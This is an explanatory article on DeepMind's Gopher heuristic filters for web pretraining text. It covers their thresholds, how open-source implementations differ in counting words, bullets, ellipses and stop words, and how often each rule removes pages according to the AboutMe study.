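# The Gopher Text-Filtering Rules and the Writing They Reject

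## What are the Gopher rules, and what were they meant to remove?

A large language model first learns by predicting each piece of text in its pretraining corpus from the pieces before it. This corpus comes largely from the public web, and much of the web is junk, such as menus, error messages, and strings of keywords written for search engines. Developers therefore check every page and discard the ones that fail. They use trained models, heuristic filters, or often both, with the heuristic filters first. Heuristic filters are hand-written rules that count surface features of a page, such as how many words it has or how many of its lines begin with a bullet, and keep or discard the page based only on those counts.

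The most copied set of heuristic filters comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and gave the rules in a single paragraph of an appendix. DeepMind did not release the model, the training data or the filtering software, so other teams wrote their own code from that paragraph. This is probably one reason why software versions of the rules differ in small ways today.

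### How a web page becomes training text

Web text for training language models usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. (Gopher is an exception, since DeepMind gathered its web pages with its own scraper.) A crawler stores each page as HTML, which mixes the main text with navigation, advertisements and footers, so the first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it included too much menu text, and that small models scored better when trained on text the researchers had extracted themselves. The extracted text of one web page is called a document, and the later rules keep or discard each document as a whole.

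The next step is language identification. A small, fast classifier scores how likely a document is to be in a given language, and documents stay in an English corpus if their English score clears a threshold, which is 0.65 for FineWeb. The heuristic filters run after that. The last step removes duplicates, because the same licence text or news story can appear at thousands of addresses. The Gopher team compared documents by their 13-word sequences. When two documents shared more than 80% of the distinct sequences found across both, the team deleted one of them at random.

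*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of Common Crawl documents left after each stage of building a corpus for the Falcon models of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Blocking bad addresses, extracting the text and identifying the language left 48% of the documents. The heuristic filters reduced that to 23%, and removing duplicates reduced it to a little over a tenth. The Gopher rules account for only part of the drop from 48% to 23%, because the filtering stage also cut undesirable lines (social media counters, "sign in" buttons) and dropped any document that lost more than 5% of its text that way.

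### The rules and their limits

Appendix A of the Gopher paper sets these limits on a document:

| Rule | What it measures | A document passes if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | Number of words | 50 to 100,000 |
| Word-length rule | Mean number of characters per word | 3 to 10 |
| Symbol-to-word ratio (hash signs) | Hash signs divided by words | At most 0.1 |
| Symbol-to-word ratio (ellipses) | Ellipses divided by words | At most 0.1 |
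| Bullet-line fraction | Share of lines that start with a bullet | At most 90% |
| Ellipsis-line fraction | Share of lines that end with an ellipsis | At most 30% |
| Alphabetic-word rule | Share of words that contain at least one letter | At least 80% |
| Stop-word rule | How many of these appear: *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | At least 2 |

The companion repetition rules discard a document if more than 30% of its lines or paragraphs are duplicates, or if duplicate lines or paragraphs contain more than 20% of its characters. They also limit the share of characters in repeated word sequences. The limits range from 20% for the most frequent two-word sequence down to 10% for all duplicate ten-word sequences combined.

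Most of these limits look loose. Up to nine in ten lines of a document may be bullets, and it needs only two words from a list of eight to count as English. Rae and colleagues don't explain how they chose these numbers. The rules exclude only extreme cases and don't define good writing.

The rules also originally covered less text than their later use suggests. Gopher's training text, a collection called MassiveText, had six parts: web pages, books, news, code, Wikipedia and an older web corpus named C4. The team applied the quality and repetition rules only to the web pages, which supplied 48% of what the model trained on. A poem therefore had to pass them if it came from a web page, but not if it came from the books collection.

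### What the authors wanted to get rid of

Rae and colleagues considered the vast majority of web text too poor to train on, mainly because of automatically generated pages and text not meant for people to read, such as keywords for search-engine optimisation. In the RefinedWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues similarly describe the target as machine-generated spam full of keyword lists, boilerplate and runs of special characters. Rae and colleagues also objected to some human writing, counting social media among the problems because posts there can "lack context, coherence, or substance". This makes false rejections (documents that a careful reader would have kept), discussed later, a little harder to identify, because Rae and colleagues may have been content to lose some of what the rules remove.

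Only the stop-word rule has its own stated purpose, which is to catch documents that are "ostensibly English" but contain no coherent English. Language classifiers usually work from short sequences of characters, so they can label a long list of English product names as English, even though such a list rarely contains words like "of" or "that". Rae and colleagues say that the rule deals with the problem "adequately", but they don't report how much it caught or missed. Readers have to guess the targets of the other rules from their form. The ellipsis limits are presumably aimed at listing pages where every preview breaks off mid-sentence, and the hash limit at text full of hashtags.

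Rae and colleagues chose not to filter for quality with a trained classifier because it might favor a certain demographic or erase dialects and sociolects (the speech of particular social groups) from the data. The usual classifier of the time learned from a "gold" set of good writing, typically Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to, and then preferred web pages that resembled it. They also rejected ranking documents by the probability an existing language model assigns them. This takes a lot of computation, could introduce bias unintentionally, and favors repetitive text, which the team wanted to remove. Out of the same concern about bias, they had used Google's SafeSearch in an earlier step to block explicit pages instead of a list of banned words, since such lists disproportionately remove inoffensive writing associated with minority groups.

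This is a reasonable argument against the classifier, but it gives much less support to the rules. Although readers can see what a rule rejects more easily than what a classifier rejects, a rule may still reject some writers' text more often than others', and the eight stop words are all in standard spelling. The team checked that small models learned better from the filtered text, but the appendix has no comparable check on dialects. The team did not claim to have settled the matter, and called filtering for quality while preserving dialect coverage "an important direction for future research".

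Later adopters have been more uneasy about the term "quality filter". *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open corpus of three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), uses the Gopher rules but says in a footnote that the term is a poor one, because such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

### One failure is enough

A document is kept only if it passes every rule. The rules are not combined into a total score, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another.

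Take the sentence "The cat and the dog sat on the mat". It has 26 letters in nine words, a mean of 2.89, and the minimum is 3. A page of reading practice for beginners in this style can consist entirely of real words, contain "the" and "and" in every line, hold no hash sign, bullet or ellipsis, and still go in the bin for want of a ninth of a character per word. (Count the full stop as part of the last word and the mean is exactly 3, which passes. Software differs on such points.)

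A cascade of rules can also discard many good but unusual documents, even if each rule discards few. The table has eight limits, and the repetition rules add thirteen. Suppose each of the 21 wrongly discarded 1% of good documents. If the errors were independent, the cascade would lose 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%, of good documents. If all 21 errors fell on the same documents, it would lose 1%. The total loss therefore depends as much on how far the rejections overlap as on how strict each limit is.

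Software applies the rules in the same way. NVIDIA's *Heuristic Filtering*, a page in the documentation of its data-cleaning toolkit NeMo Curator, chains the rules as successive stages, so the final file contains only documents that passed all of them. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rejects a document at its first violation and skips the remaining checks. This saves computing time but leaves no record of how many rules the document would have failed.

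Using the rules this way is optional. NeMo Curator has a mode that attaches each score to the document and removes nothing. Gowtham and colleagues use the opposite logic later in the same pipeline, where two trained classifiers judge each document and approval from either is enough to keep it, so that one can recover what the other would have lost. Although they kept the Gopher rules as a gate, they object to whole-document decisions in general because these discard good text inside noisy pages, and they prefer to cut bad lines where they can.

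### Who uses the rules

DeepMind reused its own filtered text for Chinchilla, the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), but lowered the web share of the training mix from 48% to 45%. RefinedWeb then adopted both the quality and the repetition rules, partly because, like Gopher, it aimed for what its paper calls neutral filtering. It used no machine-learned filter beyond language identification. The paper warns that the rules can remove too much when developers apply them unchanged to languages other than English. Dolma kept every Gopher rule, citing the Gopher paper's case against model-based filters, and added a C4 rule that drops paragraphs without closing punctuation. FineWeb applied the rules at their original thresholds to 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

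The NeMo Curator toolkit may matter more than any single corpus because its default settings, as documented for version 26.04, match every limit in the table above. A developer who turns on these filters without changing the settings gets DeepMind's 2021 limits.

Documents from 2025 and 2026 show that the rules are still widely used, though often with changes. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists the original limits for document length, word length and stop words, and the same team also used the Gopher rules in FLUX. Other projects got them indirectly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines the cleaning stage of DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, which includes Gopher's repetition filter and a stop-word filter with the same eight words. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, takes its heuristic filters for Common Crawl from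 DCLM.

Much of the recent adoption is in languages other than English, where developers have had to decide how to handle the filters' eight English stop words. *FineWeb2* (2025), which calls the Gopher filters "widely used", keeps the minimum of two stop words and derives a new list for each language from word frequencies. *From Data to Device* (2026) does the same for German, but with a ready-made list, and also adjusts the word-length limits. *Mangosteen* (2025) raises the minimum length from 50 to 200 for its Thai corpus. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) lists "Gopher/C4 quality filters" in its Turkish pipeline, and *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) used NeMo Curator's word-count and mean-word-length filters to clean its English and Indic text. The RefinedWeb warning seems to have been sound, since *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that when NVIDIA extended its English filtering to fifteen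 languages, it had to switch off some heuristic filters because their false positive rates were very high in some of those languages.

At least one recent project has dropped rules even for English-style web text. *CuraWeb* (2026) starts from the Gopher set and keeps the repetition rules, but removes several others as too likely to discard good documents. The team removed the bullet-line limit, for example, to preserve well-structured technical outlines.

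All of these projects publish their methods. The FineWeb paper notes that developers often treat their filtering recipes as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot establish whether the largest commercial models of 2026 still depend on the 2021 rules.

The rules are also used outside training. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-generated text, cleans its pages with a relaxed version of Dolma's filter, including the Gopher rules. In 2021 the rules were supposed to remove machine-generated pages, but they can now be used as a preliminary step in finding them, presumably because text from today's language models has normal word lengths and plenty of stop words.

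## How is each rule calculated, and where do implementations differ?

Each Gopher rule is a simple calculation on a document's words or lines. Rae and colleagues published the limits but left programmers to decide what counts as a word, a line, a bullet or an ellipsis, so two teams using the same limits can keep different documents.

### The formulas and one worked paragraph

Take a document with N words and L lines. The rules need these quantities:

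- mean word length = total characters in all words / N
- hash ratio = h / N, where h is the number of hash signs
- ellipsis ratio = e / N, where e is the number of ellipses
- alphabetic share = a / N, where a is the number of words with at least one letter
- bullet-line fraction = b / L, where b is the number of lines that start with a bullet
- ellipsis-line fraction = t / L, where t is the number of lines that end with an ellipsis
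- stop-word count = s, the number of different words from the list of eight that appear

The whole check, leaving the repetition rules aside for now, is then:

```
if N < 50 or N > 100000:               discard
if mean length < 3 or > 10:            discard
if h / N > 0.1 or e / N > 0.1:         discard
if b / L > 0.9 or t / L > 0.3:         discard
if a / N < 0.8:                        discard
if s < 2:                              discard
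otherwise:                             keep
```

Here is an ordinary paragraph of 60 words, written for the purpose:

> The ferry leaves the island at seven in the morning, and most people who work on the mainland have to be on it. It carries forty cars, two buses and a van with the post. In winter the crossing takes an hour. When the wind is strong, the captain waits in the harbour, and the school opens late that day.

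Splitting it at the spaces, so that a comma or full stop belongs to the word before it, gives these numbers:

| Rule | Calculation | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | words counted | 60 | pass |
| Word-length rule | 243 / 60 | 4.05 | pass |
| Hash ratio | 0 / 60 | 0 | pass |
| Ellipsis ratio | 0 / 60 | 0 | pass |
| Bullet-line fraction | 0 / 1 | 0 | pass |
| Ellipsis-line fraction | 0 / 1 | 0 | pass |
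| Alphabetic-word rule | 60 / 60 | 100% | pass |
| Stop-word rule | *the, and, have, to, be, with, that* | 7 | pass |

The paragraph comes close to failing only the length rule. It would still pass if it ended after "late", with 58 words, but without its last sentence it would have 42 words and fail.

### Five versions of the code

Public implementations differ because the rules' definitions can be interpreted in different ways. Dolma's code belongs to the open corpus of the same name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used the data-processing library DataTrove for FineWeb. NVIDIA documents NeMo Curator's filters on the reference page *nemo_curator.stages.text.filters.heuristic.string*. TextDescriptives is a Python library that measures features of a text using spaCy, a language-processing toolkit.

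RedPajama-V2 instead supplies measurements and lets developers choose their own limits and what to discard. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023) announced it as a corpus of 30 trillion tokens from 84 Common Crawl snapshots, with more than 40 measurements computed for each document. Below, a document in RedPajama-V2 "fails" when its measurement lies outside the Gopher limit.

| | Dolma | DataTrove | RedPajama-V2 | NeMo Curator | TextDescriptives |
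|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits text into words | at whitespace | with a tokenizer | at whitespace | at spaces | with a tokenizer |
| Punctuation in the word count | only if it stands alone | ignored | removed first | only if it stands alone | every mark is a word |
| Average word length | median | mean | mean | mean | mean |
| Bullets | - and * | • and - | ten symbols, without - or * | twelve symbols, without - or * | - and * |
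| Ellipsis | … only | ... and … | ... and … | ... and …, plus others such as "read more" | ... and … |
| Symbol ratio | hash signs and ellipses together | separately | together | separately | hash signs only, by default |
| Stop words | the eight | the eight | share of words on a separate list | the eight, in lowercase | every occurrence of a word on spaCy's list |

### What counts as a word

The word count is the denominator of four of the ratios, so its definition matters most. Dolma splits the text on whitespace, which is the simplest method. A tokenizer also separates punctuation from adjacent words and usually splits contractions ("don't" becomes "do" and "n't").

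The ferry paragraph has eight commas and full stops. If each counts as a word, the paragraph has 68 words, and its mean word length drops from 4.05 to 3.57. Its alphabetic share drops from 100% to 88%, because punctuation marks contain no letters. If the code strips punctuation first, as RedPajama-V2 does, the mean is 235 / 60, or 3.92. None of these differences makes the ferry paragraph fail, but they can decide whether writing in short words passes.

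Counting punctuation marks as words can make a text fail the rule on mean word length. The example text in TextDescriptives' documentation, *A library for calculating a variety of features from text using spaCy*, is the opening monologue of the first *Lord of the Rings* film. TextDescriptives counts 41 words with a mean length of 2.95 characters, just under the minimum of 3. Splitting the same text at the spaces gives 35 words and a mean of 3.46, which passes. The six extra "words" are five full stops and a comma, each one character long.

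The monologue also breaks the limit on repeated six-word sequences. The repeated words are "I feel it in the", which is only five words, and the sixth is the full stop before them. (With 35 words it would fail the original length rule anyway, but TextDescriptives asks for only 10.)

The library's default minimum for the alphabetic share is 70%, not Gopher's 80%. The lower figure may be meant to allow for the punctuation. *Filtering corpora using Quality*, a TextDescriptives tutorial, scores a forum post about audio equipment rule by rule. The post's alphabetic share is 79%, so it passes at the library's limit but would fail at Gopher's. If punctuation were left attached to the words, the share would probably be above 80%. The developers did not lower the minimum mean word length in the same way, although punctuation reduces that figure too.

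DataTrove uses two definitions in the same filter. It ignores punctuation when it counts words for the length rule, but for the alphabetic-word rule it divides by all tokens, punctuation included. A document therefore fails when it has more than one punctuation mark or bare number for every four words that contain letters. Ordinary prose stays well clear of this, with about one mark for every seven or eight words in the ferry paragraph. Clipped dialogue does not. The line

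> "No," she said. "Not today."

has five words and seven punctuation marks, counting each quotation mark. Its alphabetic share is 5 / 12, or 42%, against 100% when the code splits at spaces. A page of fiction would need a lot of such lines to fail, but a short scene could manage it.

Implementations also differ on what counts as a letter in "at least one letter". Dolma and DataTrove accept a letter from any alphabet, while RedPajama-V2 accepts only unaccented A to Z. This makes almost no difference for English text, but it matters for other scripts.

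### Mean or median

The Gopher rule uses the mean word length, but Dolma's code calculates the median, which is the length of the middle word when all the words are sorted by length. AboutMe, a 2024 study of how filters treat web pages on which people describe themselves, reused Dolma's code but had to change the median back to the mean.

The sentence "The cat and the dog sat on the mat" fails the original rule because its mean word length is 2.89 characters, below the minimum of 3. It passes if the rule uses the median, which is exactly 3 because eight of the nine words have three letters. Long web addresses can also push the mean over the maximum of 10. If a document has 50 words of four characters and four web addresses of 100 characters, the mean is 600 / 54, or 11.1, but the median is still 4.

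The median is probably the better choice if the aim is to keep good text, since a few long addresses do not make a page unreadable. But it is a different rule, and it doesn't filter out a page where most words are normal and a minority are very long strings of characters, which a developer may well want to discard.

### Dots and hash signs

An ellipsis can be written as three full stops or as a single character (…). Dolma's code detects only the single character, so a listing page whose previews all end in three full stops scores zero on both of Dolma's ellipsis measures.

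NVIDIA's much wider list, in *nemo_curator.stages.text.utils.constants*, includes both forms of the ellipsis, the same forms in brackets, an arrow-like mark (-») and the phrase "read more". A page of news summaries in which every third line ends with a "read more" link can therefore fail in NeMo Curator even if it contains no ellipses.

Implementations also differ in how they count symbols. Gopher's limit applies separately to hash signs and ellipses, as does DataTrove's, but RedPajama-V2 adds the two together before dividing by the word count. A document with six hash signs and six ellipses per hundred words therefore passes the original rule, at 6% for each symbol, but exceeds the limit in RedPajama-V2, at 12%.

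Dolma also combines the two, but counts the words that contain a symbol rather than the symbols themselves. Suppose a 60-word post has a row of ten hash signs as a divider. Dolma counts one word with a symbol out of 61, which is under 2%. DataTrove counts ten hash signs, which is about 15% and over the limit.

### One checklist, two results

The choice of bullet characters can reverse the outcome for a whole document. This checklist was made up to show it:

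```
- Shut the windows and lock the door.
- Leave the keys with the upstairs neighbour.
- Turn off the heating and the lights.
- Take the bins to the back gate.
- Water the plants in the front room.
- Put the post on the hall table.
- Feed the cat and wash its bowl.
- Ring us when you reach the station.
```

NeMo Curator's list has twelve bullet symbols, including the round bullet and several circles. It includes the "hyphen bullet", a separate character that looks like a short dash, but not the ordinary keyboard hyphen, so none of the checklist's eight lines counts as starting with a bullet, and the bullet-line fraction is zero. The checklist also passes the other rules. Splitting at whitespace gives 64 words (56 real ones and eight hyphens), with a mean length of 237 / 64, or 3.70, and an alphabetic share of 56 / 64, or 87.5%. The checklist contains four different stop words and no hash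 signs or ellipses.

Dolma counts a hyphen as a bullet. All eight lines of the checklist start with a hyphen, so its bullet fraction is 100%. The limit is 90%, so the checklist fails.

The checklist also fails in DataTrove, which recognises the hyphen as a bullet too. If the tokenizer separates every hyphen and full stop, the checklist's alphabetic share is 56 / 72, or 78%, so it would fail a second rule as well. RedPajama-V2 gives the same result as NeMo Curator because its ten bullet symbols include squares, triangles and the en dash, which is slightly longer than a hyphen, but neither the hyphen nor the asterisk.

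People who type lists by hand mostly use hyphens and asterisks, so NeMo Curator and RedPajama-V2 rarely catch a hand-typed list by this rule. If the checklist has round bullets instead of hyphens, NeMo Curator and RedPajama-V2 reject it, DataTrove still rejects it, and Dolma keeps it.

### Counting repetition

The repetition rules leave even more to the programmer. For example, Dolma counts every copy of a repeated line as a duplicate, including the first, while DataTrove counts only the later copies. Suppose a document has ten lines of equal length, with two different lines that each appear twice and six that appear once. Dolma counts four duplicates, or 40%, which exceeds the 30% limit. DataTrove counts two, or 20%, and keeps the document.

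Dolma can be the most lenient on repeated word sequences. An example is a text of 100 equally long words, without punctuation, in which one ten-word sentence appears twice and no other words repeat. The limit on characters in duplicate ten-word sequences is 10%.

- RedPajama-V2 marks every word that belongs to a repeated sequence. That is 20 words in 100, or 20%, and the text fails.
- DataTrove counts only the second copy, and divides by all characters including the spaces. If the words have five letters each, this is 50 / 599, or 8.3%, and the text passes.
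- Dolma looks at all the ten-word sequences in the text, starting a new one at each word. There are 91, and two of them are copies of each other, so the result is 2.2%.

Rae and colleagues said to avoid counting overlapping sequences twice. Dolma counts overlapping sequences in both the numerator and the denominator, so its percentage means something different from the other two. No implementation is consistently stricter than the others, so a developer who switches from one to another cannot predict whether the same limits will discard more text or less.

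Implementations also use different limits. In the sample Gopher check that Together AI published with RedPajama-V2, the maximum length is 10,000 words, a tenth of the original. Another published copy of the same code uses 100,000, under a comment that still gives the lower number. The lower limit looks like a mistake, but a developer who pasted in the first version would have lost every document over 10,000 words. TextDescriptives has a stricter default for bullets, at 80% of lines instead of 90%. NVIDIA has a filter that discards a document if more than a quarter of it is neither letters nor digits. It labels this filter as adapted from Gopher, but none of the eight original limits measures this.

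### The extractor decides what a line is

Two of the rules divide by the number of lines. A web page is structured as headings, paragraphs, list items and so on, rather than lines, so the program that extracts the text determines where the line breaks go.

A page can pass the bullet-line rule because the extractor left in boilerplate. Suppose a page has a heading, one introductory sentence and 20 bullet points. If the extractor puts each on its own line, the bullet-line fraction is 20 / 22, or 91%, and the page fails. If the extractor also leaves in a three-line footer, the fraction is 20 / 25, or 80%, and the page passes.

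Blank lines have a larger effect. Dolma and TextDescriptives split the text at every line break, so an empty line counts as a line. If an extractor puts an empty line between list items, a document containing only 20 bullets has 39 lines, of which 51% are bullets. No list in that format can reach the 90% threshold, so the rule effectively never rejects one. Blank lines also lower the fraction of lines ending in an ellipsis, but that fraction can still reach its 30% threshold.

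The extractor can disable the paragraph repetition rules too. DataTrove starts a new paragraph at each blank line. Trafilatura, a popular extractor, generally puts only a single line break between passages, so the code treats the whole document as one paragraph and has no others to compare it with. The duplicate-line rules then have to catch any repeated passages.

RedPajama-V2 starts from Common Crawl's own plain text, processed with CCNet, an older pipeline that removes duplicate lines. RedPajama-V2 counts only the lines that remain. The earlier removal may be why it has no measurement for the share of duplicate lines.

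Extractors can also apply a rough stop-word test. jusText, one of the extractors in NeMo Curator, classifies blocks of a page as main text or boilerplate partly by their density of stop words. In NVIDIA's example settings, the two thresholds are 30% and 32%. NVIDIA's versions of two other extractors, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, also use stop-word density. An extractor may therefore remove a list or table with few common words before the Gopher rules run, and loosening only those rules will not restore it. The rules also appear to remove less text than the pipeline as a whole, because they are not applied to text the extractor has already discarded.

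### Counting stop words

Rae and colleagues required at least two of the eight stop words, which most naturally means two different ones. TextDescriptives instead counts every occurrence, so a document that contains "the" ten times and none of the other seven words passes, although it would fail if only different words counted. NVIDIA describes its filter as requiring "at least 2 common English words", which fits either reading.

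The result also depends on which list of stop words is used. TextDescriptives uses spaCy's, which includes "is", "I", "it" and "in". The *Lord of the Rings* monologue has 24 stop words by that list, but only two different ones by Gopher's, "the" and "that", which is just enough to pass. RedPajama-V2 uses its own list and records the share of words that are stop words, so a developer has to choose a limit.

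NeMo Curator checks only for lowercase stop words, which NVIDIA says is a deliberate choice to remove documents with too many capitals. If the ferry paragraph were printed entirely in capitals, its stop-word count would fall from seven to zero, and NeMo Curator would discard it even though every other number stayed the same. TextDescriptives would not discard it, because it also counts capitalised stop words. Its count of 24 for the monologue must include "The" and "Much". The amount of shouting in capitals on the web gives NVIDIA a reason for its choice, but the filter can also discard old legal notices, telegrams and some safety warnings, which are written in capitals too.

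At least one open pipeline implements the rule incorrectly by matching the eight words even inside other words. "Leather" counts as a match for "the", and "stone" for "to", so a list of product names, which the rule was originally meant to catch, can pass easily.

### How lenient is the stop-word rule for prose?

For normal English sentences the rule is very easy to satisfy, and word frequencies give an idea of how easy. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English printed in 1961, the eight words make up these shares of the text, rounded to a tenth of a percent:

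| the | of | and | to | that | with | be | have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 18.6% |

Other collections give somewhat different numbers, but a total of this size is plausible. In *Word Frequency in Present-Day English*, a list based on a Georgetown University corpus, the 20 most frequent entries account for a third of all the words.

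Now assume that each word of a text is an independent draw with these frequencies. Write S for the total of 18.6% and pᵢ for the share of one of the eight words. In a text of n words:

- the chance that none of the eight appears is (1 − S)ⁿ
- the chance that no stop word appears except possibly word i is (1 − S + pᵢ)ⁿ

Adding the second expression over all eight words counts the case of no stop words eight times, when it should count once. The chance of failing the rule is therefore

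P(fewer than two different stop words) = Σ (1 − S + pᵢ)ⁿ − 7(1 − S)ⁿ

For a text of 50 words, the shortest that the length rule allows, this chance is 0.26%, or about one in 400. Most of it comes from cases where "the" appears and the others do not. If repeated occurrences count, the chance falls to 0.04%. For a text of 200 words, it is about one in 60 billion.

The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the assumption of independence is false. Words follow one another in patterns, and more importantly, the frequencies of the eight words rise and fall together across kinds of text. A catalogue contains few of any of them, and telegrams, notes and much poetry leave out both "the" and "of".

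A rough way to allow for this is to halve all eight frequencies, as if the writer had a very clipped style. This raises the chance of failure for 50 words from 0.26% to about 8.5%, but for 200 words the chance is still only about six in a million. A text is at risk when it is both short and terse, while one written in standard sentences is very unlikely to fail this rule at any length.

Junk is more likely to pass the stop-word rule when it is long, because the rule requires only two stop words regardless of length. A 5,000-word catalogue passes if "with" and "and" each appear once in a product name. A rule based on the share of stop words would reject that catalogue, but it would need a limit that suits every kind of writing.

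## How much web text does each rule remove, and how often do several rules reject the same page?

The most detailed count comes from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which examined whose writing ten common filters, including the Gopher rules, discard. The study collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator, usually called something like "about me" or "about us", and used that page to work out who ran the site, where, and on what subject. It then ran the filters on one other page chosen at random from each site, so it gives removal rates for about ten million ordinary web pages, averaging about 340 words.

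| Rule | Share of pages that fail it |
|---|---|
| Length rule | 20.1% |
| Repetition rules, taken together | 13.4% |
| Stop-word rule | 9.7% |
| Alphabetic-word rule | 3.5% |
| Ellipsis-line fraction | 1.1% |
| Word-length rule | 0.9% |
| Symbol-to-word ratio | 0.14% |
| Bullet-line fraction | 0.04% |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the failures. The bullet-line rule caught only about 4,000 of the ten million pages.

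Lucy and colleagues used Dolma's code, which recognises fewer forms of ellipsis and bullet than some other versions, so other software might well give higher figures in those rows. Their repetition rules also leave out Gopher's two limits on duplicate paragraphs.

### How far the failures overlap

The eight rates add up to 49.0%, but a page that fails three rules appears in three rows. Lucy and colleagues found that the rules removed 28.3% of pages from organisations' sites and 25.9% of pages from individuals' sites. Three quarters of the sites belong to organisations, so the overall figure is about 27.7%. (This total, and everything derived from it below, is arithmetic on the published rates.)

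Dividing 49.0 by 27.7 gives 1.8, so the average removed page broke 1.8 of the eight rules or rule groups. If the failures had been independent of each other, the share of pages removed would have been

1 − (0.799 × 0.866 × 0.903 × 0.965 × 0.989 × 0.991 × 0.9987 × 0.9996) ≈ 41%

The real loss is about a third smaller, at 27.7%, because the failures cluster on the same pages. This is much closer to the minimum possible loss, 20.1%, than to the maximum, 49.0%. The minimum is the share of pages that fail the length rule, and the maximum assumes that no page fails more than one rule.

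The rates only narrow the share of removed pages that broke two or more rules to between 28% and 77%. It would be 28% if a few pages failed many rules each, and 77% if no page failed more than two.

The length rule rejects 20.1% of pages, and the rules in the other seven rows together remove only another 7.5% of all pages. Only about 9% of the pages that pass the length rule fail any other rule. At least two in five of the pages that fail the repetition rules, and at least a fifth of those that fail the stop-word rule, are also the wrong length. Nearly all of these are presumably too short, since web pages of more than 100,000 words are rare.

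Short pages fail other rules partly because they are short. Under the assumptions that gave a 50-word text a 0.26% chance of failing the stop-word rule, a 20-word text has a 15% chance and a ten-word text about a 50% chance. One repeated phrase can also put a short page over a repetition limit. If a ten-word page contains a two-word product name twice, the name makes up 40% of its words (or 22% as Dolma counts sequences), and the limit for the most frequent two-word sequence is 20%.

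Because the rules overlap, switching one off brings back fewer pages than that rule rejects. The stop-word rule rejects 9.7% of pages, but dropping it would bring back at most 7.5%, and probably far fewer, because many of those pages also fail the repetition or alphabetic-word rules. *CuraWeb* dropped the rule as a "redundant low-precision constraint", and the overlap supports at least the "redundant" part of that description.

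The rules together therefore remove fewer pages than multiplying the rates would predict, but the losses are more concentrated. Pages of normal length written in ordinary sentences are fairly safe, while certain kinds of page fail several rules at once, so relaxing one limit does not let them through. However, the study counted all rejections without judging which pages were junk. Junk may fail many rules at once while good pages mostly fail only one, in which case false rejections would overlap less than these figures suggest and the loss of good pages would be closer to the result of multiplying the rates.

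### Which sites lose the most pages

Lucy and colleagues sorted the sites into 50 topics by the words on their "about" pages. The rules removed between 19% and 47% of pages, depending on the topic. The last column below is again calculated from the published rates, which are rounded, so its values are approximate.

| Typical words of the topic | Removed by any rule | Fail the length rule | Of the remaining pages, removed by another rule |
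|---|---|---|---|
| fashion, women, brand | 47% | 33% | 21% |
| online, store, shopping | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| products, quality, product | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| art, gallery, artist | 35% | 28% | 10% |
| photography, photographer, images | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| writing, books, book | 21% | 16% | 6% |
| blog, like, love | 19% | 13% | 7% |
| law, legal, firm | 19% | 13% | 7% |

Filtering removes many shop pages and many art and photography pages, but for different reasons. Art and photography pages are mostly too short, and those with enough text pass about as often as the average page. Shop pages often fail even when they are long enough. When the team read a sample of pages from heavily filtered topics, those with low English scores listed product names or specifications, and many had probably relied on pictures. A page with twelve photographs and a caption is a perfectly good page, but a language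 model can learn little from the caption alone, so discarding the page isn't obviously a mistake.

Even among sites on the same subject, the rules tend to reject the same pages, so differences between topics do not explain the overlap. If the length, repetition and stop-word rules had rejected fashion pages independently of one another, those three alone would have removed 60% of them, but all the rules together removed only 47%. The same calculation for law firms gives 25%, compared with an actual figure of 19%.

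Occupations follow a similar pattern. Among people who described their work, counsellors and hypnotherapists lost 16% of their pages, illustrators 38% and jewellery designers 42%. The rules tended weakly to remove fewer pages from people in better-paid occupations (a correlation of 0.21), but removal rates had no significant relationship with an occupation's prestige.

Differences between regions are much smaller. The rules removed 31% of pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe, Western Europe, Central Asia and Northern America. Some of this gap probably comes from subject matter, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites are about equipment and production, a topic where the rules remove 32% of pages. The study can't confirm this because its regressions separating region from topic covered only the other nine filters. One of those filters,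 a language classifier called CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, compared with about 1.2 times for the Gopher rules.

### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Most of the other nine filters also removed a larger share of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing and individuals may write more informally.

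| Rule | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Repetition rules | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Stop-word rule | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Alphabetic-word rule | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Ellipsis-line fraction | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Word-length rule | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Symbol-to-word ratio | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| Bullet-line fraction | 0.04% | 0.03% |

Part of the reason is that organisations run most of the shops. But the researchers found that organisations' pages were also shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages on the same topics, and contained fewer of the eight stop words. Individuals' pages did worse only on the rules for ellipses and hash signs, which informal writing might be expected to break. Those two rules affect so few pages that they barely change the total.

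The result does not show that the rules are lenient toward informal writing in general. The sample covers people who set up a website and write an "about me" page, and leaves out people who only post on forums or social media. The labels are also imperfect, since the team sorted ambiguous sites with a classifier that scored 89 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. Mislabelled sites would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

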